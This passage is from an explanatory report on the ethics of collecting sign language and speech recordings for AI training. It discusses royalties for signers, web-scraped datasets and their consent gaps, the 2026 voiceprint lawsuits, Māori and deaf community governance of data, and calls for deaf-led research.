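Carroll's commission works because the company knows which voice an app is using and can count every use. A recognition model trained on recordings of Ines and fifty other signers doesn't use any one signer's recordings when it recognises a sign. Researchers can estimate someone's influence by retraining the model without their recordings, but removing one person usually changes the model so little that the estimate is unreliable.

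A company could divide the money equally or by hours recorded. Suppose it earns $1 million from an app and sets aside 5 percent for the people whose recordings trained it. If one dataset supplied a tenth of the training data, its contributors would share $5,000. An equal split would give each of 52 contributors, the number in ASL Citizen, about $96, which is worth having. It would give each of the 99,724 English speakers in Common Voice 5 cents, less than it would cost to send.

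An open licence removes the obligation to pay even the $96. Under CC BY 4.0, the licensor grants royalty-free permission and, as far as possible, gives up any right to collect royalties. Users don't have to report what they build, so the university wouldn't know whom to bill. The university would also have to keep Ines's current bank details for decades, alongside videos it published without her name.

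Royalties are more practical when one organisation controls every sale. The clearest example is Karya, which offers royalties on resale. It already has a way to pay its workers and has dealt directly with its client companies. It is unclear how much anyone has earned from the royalties, because the total that Karya reports paying is for wages.

A university could do something similar by allowing free use for research and selling commercial licences, with a fixed share of each sale going to the signers. Ines would then earn something from the dictionary app as well as from the filming. But small deaf-owned companies would also have to pay unless the university gave them a discount, and for a sign language with few buyers, sales might not cover the cost of running the scheme.

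## Recordings used without asking the people in them

When the university asks Ines for videos, she can refuse, negotiate the fee or ask for changes to the form. Many people in the largest sign language and speech datasets had none of these choices, because the collectors took existing recordings from websites or television.

*JWSign* (Gueuwou, Siake and colleagues, 2023) lists ten datasets for translating sign language into text, with the hours and source of each. Leaving out one dataset that is part of another, they total 5,417 hours, of which 70 percent came from the web, 27 percent from television and 2.4 percent (131 hours) from laboratory sessions. The list leaves out corpora that linguists built, such as the German and Norwegian ones, but covers most of what engineers were using for translation at the time.

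### Building a dataset from web video

The WLASL team gathered about 68,000 clips from 20 websites, including ASL teaching sites and tutorials on YouTube. Each clip showed one sign, and its title gave the English label. After dropping signs with too few clips, the team had 21,083 videos of 2,000 signs. Using face recognition software, it estimated that 119 people appeared in them. Desai and colleagues list WLASL as the only one of the five main datasets of isolated ASL signs whose collectors did not get consent.

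Two Microsoft researchers built MS-ASL, a dataset of about 25,000 clips of 1,000 signs by 222 people. They also searched public videos, mostly by ASL teachers and students, and took labels from titles, captions and on-screen text. They published web addresses and time codes instead of the videos. One of them, Oscar Koller, later worked on the 2020 study that asked signers what they thought of privacy filters.

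YouTube-ASL contains longer signing with English captions. Google researchers searched YouTube for captioned videos about ASL, and skilled signers then checked which captions matched the signing. The dataset has 984 hours of video by an estimated 2,500 or more people, based on the number of channels. The team published a list of video IDs, and users have to download the videos from YouTube. Within a couple of years of this project, two of the researchers also worked on FSboard, whose signers gave consent and were paid.

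JWSign is the largest of the four, with 2,530 hours in 98 sign languages. Its videos are Bible translations from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The organization films them in studios in each country, with translators who are deaf or grew up among deaf people.

### Why the JWSign team didn't ask

Gueuwou and colleagues write that they did not seek consent from all of the estimated 1,500 people shown. They believe their research poses no risk to these people's privacy, for two reasons. They distribute links and a program that loads the videos, but no copies. They also trained only models that turn signing into text, which can't reproduce a face, and they didn't share those models.

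Both reasons concern only the team's own actions. The loading program lets other researchers train any model, including one that generates signing, which the paper calls an important research problem. The program includes a notice about the website's terms, which allow personal and non-commercial use. The notice may deter a careful university team, but it does not prevent anyone from making an avatar that looks like one of the translators.

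To count the signers, the team also ran software that turned each face into a list of 128 numbers and grouped similar lists together. This gave 1,460 people, probably an undercount, because the method worked less well for Black and Asian signers. The team did not try to find out the signers' names. It is arguable whether grouping faces without names counts as processing biometric data to identify people, but it makes "no risk" harder to accept, since the project measured the faces of people who had never heard of it.

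The team did ask the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission. It wrote to their legal offices in New York and in Thun, Switzerland, but had received no reply when it published, and it promised to respect a refusal. The organisation was the right body to ask about copyright, and it could also have helped with consent, because it presumably knows who signed in its studios and could have passed on a message. For a small team, asking it to forward a letter would have been much less work than contacting 1,500 people.

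### Television interpreters

A broadcaster that owns its footage can let researchers use it without the interpreter's agreement if the interpreter's contract gave it that right. The contract may have been signed before anyone was thinking about training data. The British dataset BOBSL and the German dataset PHOENIX, which has 11 hours of weather forecasts from nine signers, both come from television. The broadcaster's permission alone doesn't show whether anyone asked the interpreters.

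Interpreters have less to lose than the people in a corpus of conversations. They were paid for the original work, expected the public to see them, and were signing someone else's words, so the footage reveals little about their private lives. But BOBSL contains plenty of material for imitating a person's signing, with an average of about 38 hours of each signer, compared with under two hours in FSboard. A system trained on these recordings to interpret television could also compete with the interpreters for work.

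A broadcaster or its contractor has paid the 39 interpreters, so the usual excuse for not asking, that there are too many people to find, doesn't apply to them. Researchers who want broadcast footage could require the interpreters' written consent in their agreement with the broadcaster.

### What scraping makes possible

The strongest reason for scraping is that it produces far more data. The YouTube-ASL team trained a translation model on its 984 hours of video and then trained it further on the much smaller How2Sign dataset. The model scored 12.4 BLEU on How2Sign's test set, compared with about 8 for the best earlier system. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human translation. A good part of the improvement probably came from the extra videos, but some may have come from the team's use of a different type of model.

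A company like Google could afford to pay for recordings on this scale. Payments to FSboard's signers came to roughly $170 per hour of finished video, so 984 hours would cost about $167,000 at that rate. Translating the continuous signing would add a lot to that. A university with no recording budget couldn't pay for this, and the first author of *JWSign* was at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. A rule against scraping would therefore burden researchers like him much more than it would the largest companies.

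The web also has signing that would be hard to commission. YouTube-ASL includes thousands of people in their own homes and studios, signing about whatever interests them. Desai and colleagues doubt that scraping always brings this variety, because many teaching videos are professional recordings that resemble laboratory footage. They got some variety by asking 52 people to film themselves at home, but those recordings show single signs and are still much less varied than the videos on YouTube.

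For rare languages, there may be no other data. JWSign covers 98 languages, including 19 from Africa, while the other datasets in the comparison cover few outside rich countries. Speech researchers have also relied on scripture. Meta used recordings of Bible readings in more than 1,100 languages to train its Massively Multilingual Speech model. A religious text is a narrow basis for a translation tool, and the results so far are poor. JWSign's best systems had BLEU scores of 7.1 for Japanese Sign Language and 4.2 for ASL, and Gueuwou and colleagues describe their models as "far from usable and reliable". Seven of the 98 languages had no training examples. Signers of small languages have therefore received little so far in return for the use of their recordings, although the data could support simpler tools, such as one that recognises which sign language someone is using.

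Publishing links instead of files gives people some control over their videos. Someone who deletes their video from YouTube also stops new downloads through the dataset's list, even if they don't know the list exists. This is better than an open dataset of files, where they would have to find the collector to withdraw. But deleting a video doesn't remove the copies researchers have already made. Links in WLASL have gone dead over the years, so its builders offer to supply the missing videos to people who ask. Research teams need the same videos to compare scores, but supplying them also keeps in circulation clips that their owners may have taken down on purpose.

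### Public and offered

Suppose Ines posts a YouTube video to show other teachers how she signs a poem. A defender of scraping could argue that she has already chosen to let anyone watch it. A stranger can learn the signs from her video without asking, and a linguist can study it and publish the findings. In this view, training a model on it is no different.

The comparison with a human viewer is fair for recognition and for statistics drawn from thousands of people, but weaker for other uses. A viewer who learns a sign from Ines doesn't keep a labelled copy of her face, give it to other people, or test every new model on it for ten years. By posting the video, she showed that she was happy for people to watch it, and little else. She may have chosen YouTube because she could take the video down again.

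The filter study gives some evidence of whether signers would agree to share their recordings if asked. Most participants would have shared an unaltered video with deaf groups, but only 36 percent would have shared one with a public website. People who have already posted clips online may be more comfortable with public sharing, but a collector still can't assume that most signers would agree.

Asking is also more feasible than it sounds. The videos in YouTube-ASL come from roughly 2,500 channels, and one person could write to all the owners in a few weeks. The dataset would shrink, because many owners wouldn't reply and some channels show people other than their owner. A team could at least remove the videos of owners who refuse.

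Scrapers also know little about the people in the recordings they collect. Nobody can check how many of WLASL's signers are deaf, for example, or test whether a model works equally well for older signers or Black signers. The labels can also be wrong because they come from English text that someone else wrote for another purpose. Paying fluent signers to check the videos fixes some of these problems, as the YouTube-ASL team showed with its captions, but it can't establish the age or background of people nobody has spoken to.

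Desai and colleagues argue that collecting data without consent erodes trust, and that much earlier work treated sign language as a commodity and helped spread misconceptions about it. They cite deaf scholars who have made similar complaints. None of this shows how many people have turned down a later project because of an earlier one, and such people would rarely leave a record. But a signer who has found herself in WLASL may refuse the next researcher who asks her to take part, even if that researcher had nothing to do with WLASL.

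Desai and colleagues note that content creators and hosting platforms typically don't allow scraping. A researcher who believes the benefits justify it has to defend breaking the platforms' rules as well as not asking the people recorded.

### A consented dataset against a scraped one

Desai and colleagues tested whether ASL Citizen, whose 52 contributors consented, trains a better model than WLASL. Their model, which works directly on video, recognised 63.1 percent of signs in ASL Citizen's test set. The WLASL team had reported 32.5 percent for the same type of model on its own test set. ASL Citizen's test looks harder because it covers 2,731 signs instead of 2,000 and includes only people who were not in the training data.

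Scores on two different tests don't prove much, so the team also tested both models on the same clips, which came from ASL Citizen's test signers. The models had to choose among 1,075 signs that have the same English label in both datasets, excluding any sign with a known variant. A fluent signer checked 100 of these signs at random and found no mismatches.

For a third comparison, the team removed the last stage of each model, which chooses a label. They then used the features each model had learned to match each test clip to the most similar clip in ASL Citizen's training set. This puts the WLASL model at less of a disadvantage, since its results no longer depend on WLASL's labels. The table gives the percentage of signs each model identified correctly.

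| Test | Trained on ASL Citizen | Trained on WLASL |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset's own test set | 63.1 | 32.5 |
| 1,075 shared signs | 74.2 | 8.5 |
| 1,075 shared signs, matched to similar clips | 71.1 | 16.5 |

The gap on the shared signs is very large. Desai and colleagues suggest that the WLASL model did badly because its training had not prepared it for signers it hadn't seen. WLASL's random split puts the same signers in the training and test sets, so its score of 32.5 percent was probably inflated.

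Dataset size also affects accuracy, but it can't explain the whole gap between the ASL Citizen and WLASL models. ASL Citizen has 40,154 training videos, nearly twice as many as the whole of WLASL. When Desai and colleagues trained on only half of them, accuracy on the full test fell from 63.1 to 48.1 percent, and with a quarter it fell to 16.2 percent. That quarter was 10,924 videos, fewer than WLASL provides for training, yet the model did better at choosing among 2,731 signs than the WLASL model did at choosing among 1,075.

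The ASL Citizen model also had an advantage because the test resembled its training data. The training and test contributors recorded themselves in the same way and copied the same signer, while the WLASL model was trained on teaching videos. Desai and colleagues didn't test both models on WLASL's videos, where the ASL Citizen model would probably have lost some of its lead.

The experiment shows that a consented dataset can be much better for a purpose its collectors had in mind, here a video dictionary. It doesn't show that consent is the cause, and it's hard to see how it could be, because a signed form doesn't change the video a model is trained on. But collectors who ask people tend to know who is in each clip, so they can separate the signers properly. They can also recruit fluent signers and tell them which sign to make, so the labels are right from the start. A scraper can pay for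 some of this afterwards. The result is still evidence against the claim that asking people means settling for a worse model, at least for single signs. For continuous translation, the YouTube-ASL result points the other way.

### What audits of audio datasets found

Speech researchers have scraped recordings on a larger scale than sign language researchers. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video. It found that since 2019 web crawling, synthetic data and sites such as YouTube had overtaken all other sources of speech and video data. Fewer than 33 percent of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80 percent of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions.

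The two figures differ because a team can put a permissive licence on material whose owners forbid commercial use. Both figures cover text as well as speech and video, and measure what the owners allow. A podcast could therefore count as unrestricted even if a guest never expected her voice to be used to train a model.

In 2024, William Agnew and colleagues reviewed hundreds of audio datasets and examined the audio in seven of the most prominent in detail. They found large amounts of copyrighted work, fewer women's voices than men's, and toxic stereotypes about marginalised groups. They also built a website where artists can search for themselves in the data. This is a modest remedy, but most speakers have no such tool, and they can't object to a use they don't know about.

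### A volunteer reader and two voice actors

Linda Johnson recorded books for LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright works aloud and release the recordings into the public domain. In 2017 Keith Ito, a software developer, cut her readings of seven non-fiction books into 13,100 short clips, nearly 24 hours in all, and released them as the LJ Speech dataset, named after her initials. It became one of the standard datasets for speech synthesis, and researchers have trained so many systems on it that anyone who has listened to demonstrations of synthetic speech has probably heard an imitation of her voice.

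Nobody broke a copyright rule, because LibriVox readers put their recordings in the public domain, and the organisation warns them that other people may sell the recordings. Johnson's permission was at least as wide as that of a Common Voice volunteer. But Common Voice tells volunteers that their clips will help build voice technology, while someone who reads a history book for LibriVox is thinking of listeners. In 2017 few readers would have guessed that a program could learn to say anything in their voice. Johnson's case is the clearest example in speech of a valid permission that is poor evidence of what the person had in mind. Writing to her before the release would have taken Ito little effort, because a dataset with one speaker needs only one person's agreement.

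Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, allege that clients broke an agreement about how their recordings would be used. The clients were strangers who hired them through Fiverr, a website for freelance work, and paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors say the clients promised that the recordings were for research or for internal use as test scripts. Lehrman later heard a chatbot on a podcast speaking in what he took to be his own voice. The couple traced the voices to Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, and sued it in 2024.

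In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed Lehrman and Sage's trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. He let them continue with claims for breach of contract and under state laws on consumer protection and on the commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice. Copyright protects a particular recording, and a new sentence in an imitated voice doesn't copy any recording, so people in this position have to depend on contracts and state law. Lehrman and Sage had messages in writing about the purpose of their recordings, which many people in scraped datasets would lack.

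Two more voice cases got past the first stage late in 2026. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end a suit by David Greene, a former public radio presenter, over a voice in its NotebookLM software. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that The Chicks and 15 other artists joined the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery in suing the AI music company Suno over voiceprints and likenesses. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the facts are as alleged. Resemblance alone won't decide such cases, because a synthetic voice can resemble a famous one by chance or because the company hired an actor who sounds similar.

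### The voiceprint suits of 2026

The largest legal test so far began in Chicago in May 2026. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) describes nine class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The defendants are Adobe, Alphabet with its subsidiary Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. The seven people suing include the retired television reporters Carol Marin and Phil Rogers, two audiobook narrators and several podcasters. They argue that the companies trained voice models on their published recordings without the written notice and release that Illinois requires for voiceprints.

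In the *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by their law firm, Loevy & Loevy, the plaintiffs argue that a model that can copy a voice from two seconds of audio must have learned how voices differ. They say it learned this by extracting voiceprints from its training recordings, and that those voiceprints are now inside the model. They compare their treatment with that of celebrities such as Judi Dench and John Cena, whose voices Meta licensed in 2024, reportedly for millions of dollars each. They also point out that Meta doesn't offer automatic voice translation for Reels, its short videos, in Illinois or Texas, which both have biometric laws, and argue that this shows the company knew the law applied.

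The comparison with the celebrities is a good argument about fairness but a weaker legal one, because Meta paid Dench for a product that speaks in her recognisable voice, and nobody alleges that Meta AI offers a Carol Marin voice. The argument about the model's abilities is also incomplete, because such models learn about voices in general and can copy people who were never in the training data. Copying Marin well wouldn't prove that a model had ever processed a recording of her.

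Loevy & Loevy plead "on information and belief" that the companies used the recordings, which means the plaintiffs believe this but can't yet prove it. Their evidence is that Rogers, for example, has thousands of hours of clear speech online under his name, which is the kind of audio such models need. When Meta announced Voicebox, one of the models, it described the training data as more than 50,000 hours of public domain audiobooks. If that description was complete, the data wouldn't include a television reporter's broadcasts, though it might include a LibriVox volunteer's readings. The complaint also covers other models, for which Meta hasn't published a full list of sources.

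Loevy & Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026) treats Apple's silence about its voice data as evidence that it used recordings without proper licences. Apple explained in 2024 where it got the text for its language models, but the plaintiffs say it has never done so for the voices behind Siri or its computer-narrated audiobooks. They reason that a company with properly licensed data would want people to know. The suspicion is reasonable, but companies also keep their sources secret to avoid helping competitors.

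The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) quotes Apple's lawyers objecting that the plaintiffs suing over AI voice training "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss their cases in late July, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). By August the nine suits were before seven different judges, and Apple wanted a single judge to hear them all. In October, Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* still described the allegations as unproven. It lists questions for the courts, including whether the data could identify a speaker, whether the company collected or controlled it, and where the conduct took place.

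The Illinois act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs claim under five separate parts of the act, which would give each person $5,000 to $25,000. They believe that Apple used recordings of hundreds of thousands of people. At $5,000 each, damages for 200,000 people would come to $1 billion. Meisel reports that the first settlement over voiceprints under the act was in 2023, when Whole Foods paid $300,000 to settle a case by 330 warehouse workers, about $900 each before lawyers' fees. The plaintiffs also want the courts to make the companies name their sources, and destroy the models or retrain them without the recordings. The list of sources might be the most valuable part for the people recorded, because it would let those who aren't plaintiffs find out whether they were included.

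Courts have treated a company's own users differently in other cases. In January 2026 an Illinois judge certified a class of Siri users, which lets them sue Apple together. The plaintiffs in the newer Apple case estimate that the Siri class has 2.6 to 3.9 million people. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* explains that members could swear that they had used Siri in Illinois, and the court could check this against their Apple accounts and locations. In June a California federal judge refused to end an Illinois woman's case against Meta because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her voice recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. But in September a judge dismissed a similar case against Meta because the man suing had agreed to Meta's use of his data when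 he opened his account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

Users can often prove that a company has their recordings, but they may have accepted terms that allow it to use them. Marin and Rogers say they never accepted any terms covering AI training, but they can't see what is in the training data. A signer in a scraped public dataset is in a better position than either group. WLASL, MS-ASL and YouTube-ASL all publish where their clips came from, so Ines could check the lists for her videos and, if they are there, prove they were used. She would still need a law that covers her, and this one might not apply to a university in Illinois or a researcher abroad. Unfortunately, collectors have a reason to keep their sources secret, because publishing them makes it easier for people to complain or sue, and a company that doesn't publish them can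 answer that nobody has shown their recordings were used.

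## Who decides for a language community

The reporters and voice actors suing in Illinois object to what companies did with recordings of their voices, but a model also affects people who were never recorded. BOBSL, the British television dataset, shows 39 interpreters. *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) cites a British Deaf Association estimate that about 87,000 people use British Sign Language (BSL) as their first language. If all 39 interpreters let a company use their signing in a translation app, a hospital could buy the app so that it could book fewer interpreters. This would affect deaf patients whose regional signs the app can't recognise, even though they had no part in the agreement.

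The British Deaf Association asks how sign language AI systems will cope with regional signs, and whether developers will study Black and ethnic minority signers as closely as white ones. Contributors have little control over which signs a dataset includes. The Sem-Lex team, for example, discarded any sign that wasn't on a fixed list. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues point out in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (2024) that dictionaries have historically favoured the signing of white people. A dataset can therefore include Black signers and still leave out signs they use among themselves.

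The case for giving a language community a collective say over a dataset is strongest when the dataset is the main one for its language, or when a public service will depend on it. A patient, for example, can't choose another app if the hospital has bought only one. But being affected isn't enough to justify a veto. A deaf teacher who publishes a textbook also influences how other people sign, and nobody expects her to hold a vote first, but her readers can choose another book.

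### Five kinds of ownership

Bragg and colleagues distinguish five kinds of ownership of sign language data. The table shows how each applies to the videos that Ines, the deaf teacher, filmed for the university.

| Kind of ownership | What it involves | Who would have it for Ines's videos |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Storing the files and giving others access | The university, then anyone who downloads a copy |
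| Legal | Legal responsibility for the dataset, or the right to act against misuse | The university, if Ines transferred her copyright |
| Monetary | Earning money from the dataset | The university, but under CC BY 4.0 anyone may sell copies |
| Cultural and linguistic | Rights that come from deaf communities' relationship with their language | Deaf signers, though nobody agrees on what the rights are |
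| Perceived | Being the owner in the public's eyes | Ines, the university or a deaf association, depending on whom one asks |

Ines and the university can settle the first three by contract. The cultural kind is harder to settle, because a deaf association might be claiming a right to be consulted, a share of the income, or the power to refuse certain uses.

The owner of a dataset also has to pay for servers, protect them from attack, delete videos when contributors have the right to request it, and take the blame for misuse. Bragg and colleagues note that these duties become more complicated when many people share ownership. A community that wants to hold its own data therefore needs an organisation with staff and a budget.

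Putting the recordings in the public domain would avoid the need for an owner. A deaf student with no money could then study them or build a tool. But Bragg and colleagues warn that deaf people may need training to make full use of open data, and that the hearing majority may drown out their views about what to build.

### The CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have also seen outsiders collect and keep data about them. The CARE principles, which a group of scholars set out in a 2020 paper, are a response to this. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In Ferrara's summary, data should benefit the community as a whole, and the community should have the authority to govern it. People who work with the data owe the community respect and should help it build its own skills. Community members should be the ones who judge the benefits, harms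 and future uses.

Ferrara argues that the principles apply equally to deaf signing communities. She writes that deaf people have also been exploited through data and that hearing people probably still control most of the data about them. Researchers should therefore help deaf people use the data for their own purposes, and deaf communities should have authority over how others use it.

Ferrara's Norwegian corpus meets some of these principles better than others. Before deciding how to publish it, she consulted a focus group of deaf people and the representative for Norwegian Sign Language at Norway's Language Council. But Ferrara, who is hearing, still decides who gets the restricted recordings. She expects someone else to take over as manager in time, which would be a chance to give the job to a deaf-led body.

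### How Te Hiku Media keeps control

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind the Kaitiakitanga Licence, is an example of authority to control for speech data. Its staff first explained the project to elders, won their support and asked them to record phrases at the station. The staff needed far more speech than the elders could provide, so they ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of audio, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

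Te Hiku then built its own models. Its speech recognition is 92 percent accurate for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and 82 percent for bilingual speech, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Keoni Mahelona, who works on the technology at Te Hiku, advises communities to keep their recordings off "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. In his slides, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), he recommends open software and hardware instead.

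Other developers can use Te Hiku's speech tools through an interface called Papa Reo, but its licence prohibits using them for surveillance, tracking or building Māori corpora (Kukutai, 2024). Without the ban on building corpora, a company could use Te Hiku's own software to transcribe Māori broadcasts and assemble a rival dataset.

Individuals still make their own choices. Recordings made in Rongo, a pronunciation app, stay on the learner's phone unless the learner shares them. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of any shared recordings and the app's scores for them. In Kaituhi, another Te Hiku tool, guardianship stays with whoever submitted the data.

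Te Hiku's control over its recordings and tools depends on money. Mahelona lists $15 million in funding, and a treaty claim over 4G radio frequencies paid for the speech recognition research. The New Zealand government also funds a seven-year programme in which Te Hiku is building a platform for smaller Indigenous communities to make their own language tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Few deaf associations have comparable resources. Te Hiku's control is also limited to what it holds, so its licence can't stop a company from training on Māori speech from elsewhere.

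Māori don't all agree on the right terms. Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

A project at the University of Waikato raises the question of what a community can decide after an individual has agreed. Kingsley Eng, a master's student supervised by Te Taka Keegan, made a synthetic voice that speaks te reo in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. The voice is hard to tell from the original speaker's, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). Keegan explains in 1News' *What is real?* (2025) that the speaker legally gives up their right to the voice. He thinks that from a Māori perspective, the speaker's family, clan and tribe all have a say, because the voice belongs to a community.

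By May 2026, Keegan had decided against releasing the model publicly and was discussing it with three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. He wants the tribes rather than the university to be its guardians. A Wellington company has donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which both will have to be paid for.

African and Indian projects have put more emphasis on sharing benefits. NOODL, the African licence, gives users in poorer countries better terms, but the dataset's owner chooses the licence, so speakers have a say only if the owner gives them one. Karya's royalties on resale give its Indian workers some monetary ownership in Bragg and colleagues' sense, but don't by themselves let the workers decide who may use the recordings.

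### Does the comparison with Indigenous peoples hold?

Schools suppressed the languages of both Deaf and Indigenous communities. In 1880, an international congress on deaf education in Milan voted to ban sign language, as Tang and Piper recount in *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (2026). Outsiders have also built careers on data about these minorities, who had little say in its use.

Māori organisations can base a claim to their language on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the Crown has broken the treaty, agreed that te reo, the Māori language, is a taonga, or treasure. Mahelona notes that the tribunal's recommendations generally aren't binding and that the Crown carried them out to varying degrees.

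Deaf associations have weaker legal tools. The United Nations disability convention requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people through their representative organisations. The BSL Act 2022 makes British government departments report on how they promote BSL, and Norway's Language Act makes the state responsible for promoting Norwegian Sign Language. None of these laws lets a deaf association stop a university or company from publishing recordings it has the signers' permission to use.

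It's also less clear who belongs to a deaf community than who belongs to a Māori tribe. Māori tribes trace membership by descent and have their own governing bodies, such as the three that Keegan approached. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn to sign at school or later. Some hearing people with deaf parents have signed since infancy. A deaf Māori signer belongs to two communities that might disagree. The boundaries of a sign language can be uncertain too. Tang and Piper note that China has no standardised national sign language, and cite an estimate that Indonesia would have more than 500 sign languages if linguists named every regional and urban variety.

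A national deaf association is the obvious body to decide for signers because it has members and elected leaders, but it may know little about signers who rarely come to its meetings. The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) ran into this problem when partners in a translation project asked its staff how to depict a non-binary signing avatar. The staff felt unable to answer for non-binary deaf people and tried to interview some instead.

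Three of the CARE principles are easy to apply because a researcher can act on collective benefit, responsibility and ethics without first deciding who speaks for the community. The fourth, authority to control, requires that decision. An association that included other groups of signers could reasonably have authority over a shared dataset, but it would have a much weaker claim over what one signer does with her own videos.

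### Who leads sign language research

Desai and colleagues, all five of whom are deaf or hard of hearing, studied what sign language researchers choose to work on. They searched a large archive of computer science for papers from January 2021 to November 2023 and kept 101 papers about models that take signing as input.

| What the papers or datasets have in common | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers motivated mainly by communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society | 64 of 101 |
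| Papers that rely on glosses | 51 of 101 |
| Papers on continuous signing that use a dataset made up only of interpreters | 41 of 60 |
| Public datasets whose contributors are all deaf or hard of hearing | 16 of 43 |
| Public datasets that don't state who the contributors are | 12 of 43 |

Most papers on continuous signing use the same three datasets of interpreters, although most interpreters are hearing and may sign differently from deaf people. Gallaudet University, which teaches in ASL and English, says companies and researchers must build ASL training data from videos of deaf signers who represent the diversity of signing communities.

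Desai and colleagues write that hearing researchers who don't sign lead most of the work, and they attribute the field's habits to this, but their review didn't measure who led the projects or count deaf authors. A hearing team could choose interpreter footage out of ignorance, or because it was the only large dataset available. The review is more credible because two of the reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, which they also criticise.

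They call for deaf researchers to lead the field, but warn that projects can use a deaf colleague as a token and that attention may go to deaf people who already have the most power. They describe themselves as privileged in education and literacy. They also don't think adding a deaf person to each project would be enough, because there are too many projects and too few deaf researchers.

### Co-creation fatigue

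European funders have tried to involve deaf people by requiring developers to work with future users, an approach project teams often call co-creation. *Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) describes the European Union of the Deaf's part in two projects that ran from 2021 to 2023 and aimed to build phone apps that translate between signed and spoken languages. EASIER had 14 partners and a €4 million grant, and SignON had 17 partners and €5.6 million.

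The EUD led the work on user involvement in both projects, and deaf people influenced the results. After users rejected some proposed uses, SignON limited itself to low-risk situations, mainly in hospitality. But neither project had a deaf academic as principal investigator. The EUD and the Flemish Sign Language Centre were the only partners with deaf staff in leadership roles.

Co-creation fatigue is the weariness people feel after repeated requests to help develop technology that has brought them little benefit. Developers want feedback on each new version. The EASIER and SignON projects ran at the same time and asked deaf people in several countries similar questions, often about technology so basic that the answers were similar everywhere. Research money is concentrated in a few smaller European countries, where the same deaf people can receive repeated requests. EASIER paid its app testers,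 but SignON didn't pay audience members for feedback at its public events.

Deaf staff also got tired from booking interpreters, teaching hearing colleagues how to communicate with deaf audiences and using their own contacts to find participants. The EUD had to pay for interpreters itself while it was applying for grants. Some hearing colleagues also pressured deaf staff to take part in data collection, which casts doubt on whether those staff members' consent was voluntary, however good the consent form was.

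De Meulder and colleagues rely on informal observations by two EUD employees who worked on the projects, so they can describe fatigue but not how common it is. Still, the pressure on a small community is easy to understand when every project has to consult it. The team suggests varying the format, for instance with one-to-one interviews, and having deaf researchers lead and decide what is worth asking. De Meulder also co-wrote the review of 101 papers, so the two works aren't independent calls for deaf leadership.

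### What deaf people want from a say

For *Nothing about us without us* (2025), Atwell, Bragg and colleagues contacted more than 120 individuals and organisations in 35 countries to ask about sign language technology. They received 42 responses, from 21 deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and 9 hearing people. The two most common worries, each chosen by 28 respondents, were that hearing people would make money from the technology and that few deaf people would lead or contribute to it.

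Of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 21 thought people should develop the technology and only one thought they shouldn't. The other 11 gave their own answers, and several said their support depended on deaf people being involved. Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a deaf lecturer who wasn't part of the study, told Northeastern University that she would support only deaf-led companies.

The sample is too small to show what deaf people in general think. The survey was in writing, which excludes some signers, and all the researchers were hearing. But many of these respondents didn't seem to object to the technology itself, so an association that opposed every dataset might not reflect its own members' views.

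Hickman and colleagues propose a way for deaf people to make decisions, not just be consulted, when British public bodies buy AI systems for BSL. The heads of the British Deaf Association and the World Federation of the Deaf wrote the report's foreword. The report recommends setting up an independent oversight body with a deaf majority and requiring suppliers to disclose their training data. Deaf representatives could recommend not using AI at all. Before consulting anyone, a public body would write down which decisions deaf people can influence or control, who has the final say, and how to settle disagreements, including those among deaf people.

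The report draws on existing research and doesn't test whether deaf governance prevents the harms it describes. It also covers how public bodies commission AI systems, not how researchers publish datasets. But a hospital that refused to buy a model without knowing whose signing had trained it would give developers a commercial reason to get consent. Loughrey, Brosens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards equitable artificial intelligence for deaf and hard of hearing*, likewise want deaf representatives involved when public authorities decide whether to replace interpreters with technology. Two of its authors led SignON, so the demand doesn't come only from critics of such projects.

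### When a signer and an association disagree

Suppose the university films 40 deaf signers, including Ines, and plans to publish everything under CC BY 4.0. The national deaf association expects companies to use the videos to build cheap avatars that replace interpreters, so it asks the university not to publish. Ines understands the risks and wants her videos published.

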